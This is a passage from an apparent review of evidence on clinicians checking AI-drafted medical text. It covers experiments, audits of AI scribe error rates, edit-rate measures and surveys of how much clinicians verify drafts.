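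When editing directly, doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts and sent the rest unchanged. They changed 51 when they could instruct the model. Some corrections were important. One draft told patients that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, and a doctor corrected it to say that they do. Another advised six hours without food, but a doctor said two is enough for surgery under local anaesthetic.

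There is no separate count of errors in the original drafts, so it is unknown how many of the 110 should have been changed. One doctor normally told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left in advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues treat this as a sign of automation bias. It may also have been a reasonable decision, since surgeons differ on such timings and another doctor in the study thought hospitals would prefer everyone to give the same advice.

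Instructing the model created a new source of error. In five cases, the model did not do what the doctor intended. One doctor asked it to remove the third sentence, and it removed the second. The interface highlighted every change, which helped doctors catch these mistakes. The simple escaped-error formula does not account for this source of error because it assumes that review adds none. Doctors spent an average of 85 seconds on answers they changed by instructing the model, compared with 50 on those they edited directly and 52 on those they wrote themselves.

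An older experiment, published by Chen and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024, found that drafts influence what clinicians write even when they can change everything. It used GPT-4 and questions from 100 simulated cancer patients. According to Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, the replies clinicians wrote alone differed significantly in content from both the model's drafts and the replies they wrote with its help, so the assisted replies resembled the drafts more than the clinicians' own replies.

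Resemblance to the draft is not harmful in itself, because a draft may include useful advice that a busy doctor would leave out. But 7.7% of the drafts would have posed a safety risk if sent unedited. The errors tended to come from poor clinical judgement, such as getting the urgency of a situation wrong, more than from wrong medical facts. A reader who accepts the draft's assessment may correct every factual error and still advise waiting when the patient should go to hospital. The model is several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to how often current drafts are unsafe.

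### Regulatory text

Studies of regulatory writing have mostly measured how much time AI saves. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) tested a tool that drafts summaries for applications to begin testing a drug in people. For two applications, the tool cut the time for a first draft from an estimated 100 hours to 3.7 and 2.6 hours. An experienced regulatory writer found no critical errors but thought the drafts put the emphasis in the wrong places. The study evaluated the drafts and does not show how a reviewer would have responded to a critical error.

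*Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* covers 122 drug-safety cases that Bayer's French team handled over four months, and also focuses on time. Neither study shows whether a quality unit would catch the wrong soaking time in the cleaning procedure. An experiment could test this by giving all reviewers the same flawed procedure and attaching the cleaning study for half of them. If that half caught more errors, access to the source would be the cause.

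### Ignoring a useful summary

People can also trust AI text too little. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, asked eight physicians to answer 19 questions about each of eight real patients with heart failure. The questions tested how well the physicians could find facts in a record, and did not require them to make a diagnosis or edit a draft. The physicians had the health record for every patient and, for half of the patients, also a GPT-4o summary with references to the original notes.

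Access to a summary did not significantly change physicians' accuracy (86.7% with it, 88.1% without) or time (9.5 minutes with it, 10.3 without). But physicians who used the summaries for more of the questions finished faster, with no sign that they were less accurate. Some physicians benefited little because they barely used the summaries. Participants' comments suggest that even small inaccuracies led some physicians to disregard the summaries entirely. Verma and colleagues did not measure this directly, so it is only a plausible explanation for the lack of a significant time saving.

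Giving up on a tool after one mistake can be reasonable, because one error is some evidence about the rest of the text. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites earlier research which found that people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate. If doctors do this with AI summaries, they may spend time searching records for facts that the summaries already give correctly.

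Some of the physicians' caution seemed to match how far the summary could be trusted on a given type of question. They relied on the summary alone for 82.7% of questions about cardiac procedures, but for only 27.6% of questions about reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. A procedure listed in a summary is easy to confirm, but a summary that lists no reason to avoid a drug may have left one out.

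### From the experiment to the working day

The main strength of these experiments is random assignment. Because of it, the Pakistani trial gives good evidence that wrong recommendations lowered scores, which a survey or an editing record could not do. The size of the effect in a hospital is much less certain.

One reason is the small number of participants. Sharma and colleagues collected 432 answers, but from only nine doctors, all of whom worked for the same hospital group. Collecting more answers from the same nine would reveal little about anyone else. The number of participants matters because people vary so much. In the radiology pilot, one of the three readers cut the average time per report from 717 to 398 seconds with AI drafts, while another took slightly longer with them than without.

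Errors were also unusually common. Half of the recommendations in the Pakistani trial's error group were wrong, as were 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main part of the mammogram experiment. This makes the average harm look larger than it would be with a better tool. If a wrong recommendation lowers performance by 28 points and one recommendation in 50 is wrong, the average loss is about half a point per case, and the benefit of the other 49 could easily outweigh it. But people may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a doctor might be more likely to accept the one wrong recommendation in 50.

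The cases used in experiments also differ from real work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised research on diagnostic support has used fixed written cases or structured tasks. A written case usually gives the doctor all the relevant facts. A doctor signing a visit note can compare the draft with their memory of the visit, which may help, but also has other patients waiting. Participants in a simulation also know that their mistakes will not hurt anyone.

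Studies in working clinics, by contrast, include the workload but often don't count errors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a comparison by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies to patients. Physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. These results don't show whether the extra reading caught mistakes. NYU Langone has planned a randomised trial that would give its summary tool to some clinicians and not others, and compare the quality of their notes and the time they spend on them. The trial won't show what share of errors clinicians catch unless someone also counts the errors in the drafts before the clinicians edit them.

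## Audits of AI drafts: what reviewers have to catch

In several of the experiments on flawed AI text, researchers chose how many errors to insert. Audits measure how often AI drafts are wrong before anyone corrects them, by comparing the drafts with what people said in the consultation or with human-written notes. Published error rates range from about 1% to 70%, and much of that variation comes from how auditors count errors.

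### Three scribes and 142 consultations

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent audit, tested three commercial scribes as they stood in the summer of 2026. Each product processed the same 142 consultations, none of which involved real patients. Fifty-seven were recordings of UK clinicians with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated US clinic visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. One product wrote each note in two formats, which brought the total to 565 notes.

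Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 searched each note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately compared each remaining candidate with the full note and transcript. Both were instructed to reject a candidate if they could justify doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. After this review, 618 candidates remained, representing roughly 265 distinct errors because different searches often found the same one.

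Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one confirmed error. The rate for individual products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%, but these rates do not rank the products fairly because the one with the lowest rate received written transcripts, while the other two had to recognise speech.

The largest group of findings, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medicines. One clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. Another note replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Because of that false entry, a later doctor might withhold aspirin from the patient during a heart attack.

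Two of the products documented physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, yet the note had an examination section describing the patient's rash. Other notes recorded tests as done when the clinician had only planned them, including an ECG that reception still had to arrange. Fox and colleagues did not test how many of these errors a clinician would catch before signing the notes.

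The products had no access to patient records, though a scribe built into a hospital's system may. Some notes contained an invented name or sex for the patient, and in one the patient was called "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

At that rate, a clinician who signs 20 notes a day would see errors in about five. That is far more than in the earlier hypothetical example, although any one kind of error, such as an invented allergy, may still be rare. A clinic's own rate could be quite different, because the rate depended heavily on the material: it was 43.4% for the UK recordings but 13.5% for ten consultations that one of the researchers wrote without knowing about the planted details.

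### How the instructions changed the count

Fox and colleagues also tested how much the result depended on their own method. They had Claude Opus 5 judge the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes again, with the same transcripts and settings but a more lenient instruction. The model now had to keep any candidate error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

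| Judge and instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models plus a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Changing the instruction had a much larger effect, and under the lenient one almost every note was judged to need a correction. There is no independent answer key, so the correct rate is unknown. A strict count suits a hospital that wants to know about errors that are hard to dispute, but signers are supposed to do something closer to the lenient review.

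The two clinicians who checked samples of the results also seemed to apply a lenient standard. A physician among the authors agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and a clinician from outside the study agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be real errors. The models may have been too strict, or people may tend to agree when someone shows them a suspected error. Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation tools, so they have an interest in showing that evaluation matters, but they published their instructions and all 618 findings, so others can check the judgements.

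The strict instruction also changed the mix of errors. The models confirmed 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. Establishing that a transcript doesn't contain a fact is fairly easy, but deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note takes judgement. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the models had rejected 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Omissions made up 23.1% of the confirmed errors, compared with 54% to 86% in three earlier audits with human judges. The companion paper *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that language models are close to chance at detecting omissions, so the audit probably undercounts them.

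In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud while one of two commercial AI scribes recorded the conversation, then checked the draft note for errors. They found 127 errors, 88 of them omissions, and 31 of the 44 drafts (70%) contained at least one. The residents had just spoken the doctor's lines, so they probably knew the conversation better than a clinician who reviews a note after seeing several more patients, and could find more errors. The paper came out in January 2025, so the products were probably 2024 versions or older.

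### Twenty vendors and two conversations

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, has approved 20 vendors from which healthcare providers can buy AI scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes the accuracy test used in selecting them. Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes.

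Twelve of the 20 approved systems (60%) recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine (45%) invented content, including referrals for therapy and blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two conversations, and six did so in both.

These are percentages of vendors, so they do not mean that scribes get 60% of prescriptions wrong. All the systems worked from the same recordings, and one hard-to-hear drug name could account for all 12 mistakes.

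Two conversations can show that many products make a kind of error, but they show very little about how often any one product makes it. A system that records the wrong drug in 10% of its notes has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of recording the right one in both conversations. It would take 29 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. The eight vendors whose systems recorded the right drug therefore have little evidence that their products are safer.

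The test may have made the systems look better than they are. Vendors produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario warned that they could have processed a recording several times. Accuracy accounted for only 20 of the 530 points available, and a vendor could score zero on it and still win approval. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 on accuracy.

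That leaves doctors with many errors to catch. They received guidance on reviewing the notes, but the systems did not have to make them confirm that they had reviewed them. A communiqué from the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, calls the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as procurement is disciplined and people review the notes. This assumes that reviewers catch the errors, which the Ontario test did not examine. The approved list took effect in April 2025, so newer versions of these products may do better.

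### Comparing scribes with people

A hospital also needs to know how AI drafts compare with the notes its clinicians would otherwise write. Unlike the three-scribe audit and the Ontario test, a study at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans, included notes written by people.

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes how Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing which were AI-written, using a 50-point scale that covers ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. Human notes scored higher on average for every visit and every quality.

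The gap between human and AI notes varied. For a visit about back pain it was very large, with human notes averaging 43.8 points and AI notes 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner. Two of the five recordings included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the speakers wore masks. The gaps were especially wide for the recordings with noise and masks.

The clinicians wrote their notes outside a working clinic, without the usual interruptions, so their everyday notes might score lower. The scale also has problems. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores on an earlier version were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07). Reddy and colleagues used six raters per note, which should reduce the influence of any one rater. People scored higher in all five visits, which is reasonable evidence that their notes were better, but the exact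 gaps are less certain.

The scribes were probably much older than the April 2026 publication date suggests. The comparison was part of a technology competition, and Federal News Network gave 5 January 2024 as the deadline to take part. Microsoft's *DAX Copilot—AI-powered solution wins AI Tech Sprint to reduce clinician burnout* (2024) dates the awards ceremony to May 2024. If Reddy and colleagues tested the products entered then, the results describe scribes that are now more than two years old.

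*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, by Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, found hallucinations in 31% of AI scribe notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Kuhn points out that the scribe notes were more thorough and better organised. The veterans' study found the opposite. Palm and colleagues have ties to Suki AI, which makes the scribe, and their hallucination figures come from a single yes-or-no question. Still, the 20% suggests that some errors auditors find in AI drafts would also have occurred in notes written by people.

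### Replies to patients

Reviewers can check a visit note against a recording, but a patient's message seldom has only one good reply. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI replies differed from those that clinicians wrote. They used 146,000 portal conversations from a US hospital system, dated between January 2020 and September 2024. They trained models on 144,000 of these and ran their tests on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. No patient received any of the AI replies.

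An automated judge searched the AI draft for each sentence of the clinician's reply. It estimated how much the clinician would have to add and delete, and combined these estimates into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means no editing. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 on the set of 100 partly synthetic messages. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 26% reduction in editing.

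Even a clinician's reply scored only 0.24 when used as the draft for another clinician, so clinicians evidently differ a lot in what they choose to write. Deleting a harmless sentence also affects the score much as deleting a dangerous one does, so the score doesn't measure how many drafts contained errors.

Reviewers could easily overlook how rarely some AI drafts ask about symptoms and how often they offer a medical assessment. Smaller models with minimal instructions asked about symptoms in only 2% of their replies, compared with 36% for clinicians, and offered a medical assessment in 89%, compared with 34% for clinicians. The difference may be smaller in everyday practice, because the clinicians who wrote replies for two of the test sets had a list of themes to consider, including questions about symptoms.

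Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and had constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. Checking the draft against her record might not have revealed any false statement, because the problem was a missing question.

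Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the commercial models in the study, date from 2025 and have newer successors. The more recent *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. Clinicians rated replies from two models the hospital managed itself above drafts from Epic's tool. The differences were largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness, so what a draft leaves out may depend considerably on which tool wrote it.

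### Why published rates run from 1% to 70%

Hallucination rates alone range from 1.47% to 61.6% in studies of medical summaries, according to the reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*. The 1.47% comes from a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues, in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. That rate and Biro and colleagues' figure of 70% could both describe the same drafts, even though they look incompatible.

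An audit's error rate can depend heavily on what the auditor counts. In an invented example, an auditor checks 100 drafts of 30 sentences each. Hallucinations appear in 44 of the 3,000 sentences, or about 1.5%, but in 36% of the drafts. If the auditor also counts omissions and other mistakes, 70% of the drafts have at least one error. In 20% of the drafts, an error is serious enough to affect the patient's treatment.

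| What the auditor counts | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a hallucination | 44 of 3,000 | 1.5% |
| Drafts with a serious error | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Drafts with a hallucination | 36 of 100 | 36% |
| Drafts with any error | 70 of 100 | 70% |

If hallucinations occur independently, the share of drafts with at least one follows from the rate per sentence:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

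In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult visits, which would lower the share of drafts that contain an error. Longer drafts are more likely to contain one because they have more sentences that could be wrong.

Some researchers count individual facts instead of sentences. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports errors in 46 of 2,160 pieces of information (2%) for a scribe that used video as well as sound to record medication histories. In a 2025 test of five scribes, which Kuhn reviews, Anderson and colleagues found that 26.3% of key clinical elements were missing or wrong. That test covered whole outpatient visits, which are harder to document than medication histories.

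The error rate can depend on who reviews the drafts, even when the drafts and the unit counted stay the same. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians without its help found them in 6.2%. The automated reviewer may have flagged things that didn't matter, or the clinicians may have missed real errors. In another vendor's study, the share of notes with a hallucination fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences. Reviewers can also notice errors and still approve of the note. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products left something out, but the evaluators rated every product's notes good or excellent.

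Simulated visits can raise or lower the measured error rate. Actors reading a script are easier to understand than several people talking over each other in a clinic, but an AI scribe in a simulation may lack the patient's record. Audits of real visits are limited because the clinician who was there often judges the draft. Physicians in the UC Davis pilot, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reported omissions in 18% of their own drafts and may have missed others.

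## What clinicians do with drafts: editing records, surveys and interviews

Researchers study what clinicians do with AI drafts by comparing the drafts with the signed notes or by asking clinicians how they review the drafts. A pilot at UC Davis Health, an academic health system in Northern California, collected physicians' ratings of their drafts and data on how much they edited them.

### A two-month pilot at UC Davis

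Thirty-one physicians who volunteered for a pilot used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 clinic notes in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, published in April 2026, reports how the physicians rated 356 of the drafts for errors.

Physicians filled in a short form for each draft they rated, typically about four hours after the visit. They noted whether the draft left out something they would have included, invented something, misused something people said, or contained bias against a group of patients. They also rated the severity of each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potentially serious and imminent harm if left uncorrected).

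Besides the omissions in 18% of drafts, physicians found hallucinations in 11.5% and "accidental inclusions" in 9.3%. An accidental inclusion is a real remark that the scribe misused. For example, one draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician rated 4 or 5. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, and a third left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

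If the same rate applied to all 7,545 drafts, about 400 would have contained a serious error. This estimate is rough because most physicians rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested, and the ones they skipped may have had a different error rate.

Physicians could also report only the errors they noticed. Omissions made up 45% of the errors they reported, a smaller share than in the earlier audits with human judges. This difference could mean that physicians overlooked some omissions in their own drafts, although the audits also defined errors differently. However, the form's specific questions may have helped physicians find errors they would have missed in an ordinary review.

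The pilot also measured the edit rate, the share of a draft's words that someone changes before sign-off. Because of technical problems, the scribe's vendor could supply this figure for only 960 notes. The median was 9.0%, and physicians left 143 of the notes (14.9%) unedited. Edit rates varied widely between physicians, with one changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

The vendor used this formula:

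edit rate = (words added + words deleted + words replaced) ÷ words in the signed note

The result can be high even when the physician only deleted text. If a physician cuts a 400-word draft to 200 words, the formula gives 200 ÷ 200, or 100%, even though every word in the signed note came from the AI.

### Unedited notes and unread notes

Physicians may have read the 14.9% of notes that went through unchanged carefully and found nothing to correct, since they raised no concern about 68% of the drafts they rated. If the ratings are typical, all the unedited notes could have come from drafts that raised no concern. Some could equally have contained serious errors. The published results do not link the ratings to the edits, so they don't show whether physicians corrected the 19 drafts with serious errors before signing them.

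Many edits were also unrelated to the kinds of error the form covered. Physicians edited 85.1% of the notes but raised concerns about only 32% of the drafts they rated. If the two samples are comparable, physicians edited at least 53% of notes without having a concern that the form covered.

The three ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet the median edit rate was 34.4% in the 21 of their notes with editing data. Family doctors had a median edit rate of only 8.3%, although some of their drafts scored poorly. The specialists may have wanted a different kind of note.

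The edit rate is a poor measure of safety. For example, a 300-word draft might give a dose of 50 mg when the doctor said 5 mg.

| What the doctor does | Edit rate | Dose in the signed note |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites 60 words for style and misses the dose | 20% | Wrong |
| Corrects the dose and changes nothing else | 0.3% | Right |
| Signs without reading | 0% | Wrong |

A doctor who carefully reads a different draft, finds the dose correct and signs would also have an edit rate of 0%.

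Hospitals may have no other record of whether anyone read the draft. According to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), about 70% of physicians at the University of California, San Francisco use an AI scribe, but no technical mechanism confirms that they have read a note before signing it. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine there, doubted that anyone who had just seen 49 perfect notes would be fully attentive for the fiftieth. This is one doctor's judgement, but it fits the experiments on rare errors.

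Wachter also said that typing a note used to remind him, mid-sentence, of a question he had forgotten to ask. A doctor who edits a finished draft may not get that reminder, and neither the draft nor the editing record would show that it was missing.

### What clinicians change, and why

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Irvine, compared drafts with signed versions of 200 notes to see what clinicians had changed. The notes were by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, dated from September 2024 to August 2025, and came from two scribe products. Every note contained edits, so the sample can't show how often clinicians leave drafts unchanged.

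The researchers grouped the changes into 713 units, each made up of the sentence or sentences around a change, and gave each unit one or more subject codes. Of these units, 40% involved procedures, tests or laboratory orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medications and 25.9% diagnoses. Changes to terminology (11.6%) and style (7.2%) were less common. The percentages are approximate because the eight coders agreed only moderately. Their average kappa was 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

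Clinicians therefore seem to spend much of their editing on clinical content, but these edits don't always correct errors. In one example, the clinician changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", which means epilepsy that starts in one part of the brain and resists treatment. The draft may have been true but too vague for a specialist. In another, the clinician clearly fixed an error by changing "Keppra one pump" twice a day to 500 mg twice a day. Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and the draft's wording looks like a mishearing.

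The Irvine team also interviewed 30 clinicians in January and February 2026 to find out why they make such changes. All used the scribe Abridge in outpatient clinics, and half worked in primary care. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 of the 30 mentioned editing to make notes more professional or quicker to read. Twenty-five mentioned adding detail that their specialty needs, and 25 mentioned billing, legal risk or matching the wording to the evidence. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record.

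Some of the inaccuracies were serious. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. In another case, a nurse came into the room to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy order, and the scribe included the conversation in the note. Clinicians also had to correct misspelled names of less common drugs, including some used in chemotherapy.

Drafts often sounded too certain as well. One clinician described saying "possibly this" and getting a note that stated the diagnosis as definite. Another said the draft treated a diagnosis as already confirmed unless they explained aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it. These errors are easy to overlook because the doctor did mention the diagnosis. Restoring a word such as "likely" hardly affects the edit rate but could change what the next doctor does.

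Legal caution also affects the wording. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", partly as protection in case the patient turned out to have it. Clinicians also edit for billing. A neurosurgeon described making sure the note recorded how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because insurers require this before approving an operation. A long edit may therefore reflect an insurer's rules more than any fault in the draft.

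The counts show how many people raised each reason, not how often they edit for it. The interviewers showed participants examples based on five types of edit from the comparison of drafts and signed notes, which could have prompted some answers. Twenty-seven of the 30 had used the scribe in more than 50 visits, so the interviews provide little evidence about clinicians who tried it and gave up.

### Problems that clinicians report

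Some scribe apps let clinicians comment on a draft while viewing it. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed comments from a large US hospital system where 470 physicians used Abridge for 50,123 visits between June 2024 and October 2025. The physicians commented on only 467 visits (0.93%). All the comments came from 55 physicians, one of whom wrote 151.

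The researchers used software to sort the comments by topic and removed 77 that did not concern safety. Of the remaining 390, 18.5% were about medications, such as wrong doses or unclear instructions for gradually reducing a drug. Another 15.1% were about poorly recorded discussions, including those about the risks and benefits of surgery, and 9.5% were about confusion over identity, such as statements attributed to the wrong person.

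Sleep medicine accounted for 17.2% of the comments, but this seems to be because one specialist commented often. The scribe may be no worse at sleep medicine than at anything else. The percentages describe what a few people chose to report, so a hospital shouldn't use them to judge which errors are most common.

At UC Davis, physicians who had to answer questions about each draft raised concerns about 32% of them. If the Abridge drafts were about as good, physicians would have sent one comment for every 34 drafts with a problem. This ratio is rough because the products and patients may have differed. Dai and colleagues point out that physicians may correct an error without reporting it, so drafts that drew no comments could still have contained errors.

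In a separate survey of physicians at the same hospital system, most of whom used other scribes, some said the notes needed little editing, while others found extensive editing a burden.

### An older test with dictated notes

In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) tracked errors through each stage of review in 217 notes dictated in 2016 by 144 physicians at two US health systems. Speech-recognition software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcripts from the original recordings and compared them with the text at every stage. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or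 indirectly.

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist's corrections | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician's sign-off | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

*For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a difference. Transcriptionists made most of that difference. They reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and physicians then reduced the remainder by 49%. Clinicians who use AI scribes usually receive drafts that no transcriptionist has corrected.

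Physicians could have added errors as well as removed them, so the 49% is not a true detection rate. It also doesn't show how well physicians would do without transcriptionists. Transcriptionists had probably removed the easiest errors, so physicians might have caught a larger share in the raw text, but they would also have had more than ten times as many significant errors to catch.

Some physicians evidently did not read their notes closely. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a row of question marks and a blank for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. A language model may instead fill such a gap with something plausible, leaving no mark for the physician to notice. In the three-product audit, a scribe turned an inaudible answer into an aspirin allergy.

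Half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature after the transcriptionist returned them, and one waited 146 days. Zhou and colleagues call this interval "physician review time", but it includes time the physician spent on other things. A long interval may make review worse, because the physician remembers less of what they dictated.

Even people whose only task was to look for errors had difficulty finding them all. Two annotators independently marked errors in a subset of 33 documents. Together they found 329, but only 171 of these were found by both. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary words.

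### How much clinicians say they check

Editing records don't show whether clinicians read the text they left unchanged, so researchers have to ask them. For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a large Romanian hospital and its affiliated university between January and March 2026. Their sample of 126 physicians, residents, nurses and public health specialists made up 40% of those invited. Fifty-six respondents used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week.

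Most of these regular users (89.3%) used ChatGPT, though the survey did not record which models. Their most common tasks were writing referral or discharge letters and discharge summaries. The results therefore mainly describe general chatbots and may not apply to an AI scribe that drafts a note from a recorded visit.

Regular users estimated that they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record (95% confidence interval 65.6% to 75.0%). Thirty-six of them (64.3%) had seen at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety. This percentage is a share of users and does not measure how often the tools made such errors.

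The 70.3% is an average across people, so the share of documents checked line by line could be different. Suppose one doctor drafts 40 letters a week and checks half of them this way, while another drafts 10 and checks 90%. Their average is 70%, but together they check 29 of the 50 letters, or 58%. Some of the other outputs may have been partly checked. A doctor who checks every dose in a letter and skims the rest would not count as checking it line by line.

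Users who trusted the tools' accuracy more tended to check a smaller share of outputs. The Spearman correlation was −0.31, on a scale where −1 means that checking always falls as trust rises and 0 means no such pattern. This is a modest relationship, in which trust rankings account for only about a tenth (0.31 squared) of the variation in checking rankings. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.53 to −0.06, so the relationship could be much stronger or weaker.

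Trust may lead people to check less, but people who check less also find fewer errors and so have less reason to lose trust. Similarly, users who had come across a clinically relevant error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, while those who had not said they checked 63.5%. Seeing an error may have made the first group more careful, or they may have found errors because they already checked more. A survey that asks everyone once can't show which came first.

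Regular users gave the tools' accuracy an average trust score of 44.4 out of 100, and 73.2% were concerned about factual errors. Many people evidently leave some outputs without a full check even though they know the tool makes mistakes. They may be short of time or think that some documents need less care.

Surveys of UK general practitioners (GPs) have found similar results for AI scribes. In August 2025, *Ambient AI in Primary Care* asked 141 GPs who used a scribe about errors. Heidi Health was by far the most common product. Forty-four per cent said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their documents. Just over half considered the errors insignificant or minor, but 14% said the errors had significant to critical implications.

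41% of the GPs said they corrected nearly all the documents, while 16% corrected 10% or fewer. The paper also reports that 57% corrected errors often or almost always. A GP who seldom finds an error but fixes every one would report correcting few documents but almost always correcting errors, so these figures are a poor measure of how carefully GPs review their notes.

The GPs' answers are more useful for showing where to expect errors. Thirty-eight per cent said that errors were more common when several patients or carers were in the room, 35% mentioned complex medical histories and 31% mentioned patients whose first language was not English. Clinicians may also have more to remember and less time to check in these consultations.

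*Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the survey of 598 GPs that Barts Charity used for its adoption figures. The survey did not measure checking, but more than 60% of GPs agreed that scribes carried risks such as inaccuracies and misinterpretation. Current users were less likely to see risks than GPs who had stopped using a scribe or had never used one.

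Surveys of current users may miss some of the people most worried about errors. Of the 136 GPs who had stopped, 28% cited medicolegal and liability issues, although more (32%) cited a lack of support from their practice. Medical Economics reports that some physicians at UCSF tried a scribe, caught errors and decided they couldn't trust it.

### The work of checking

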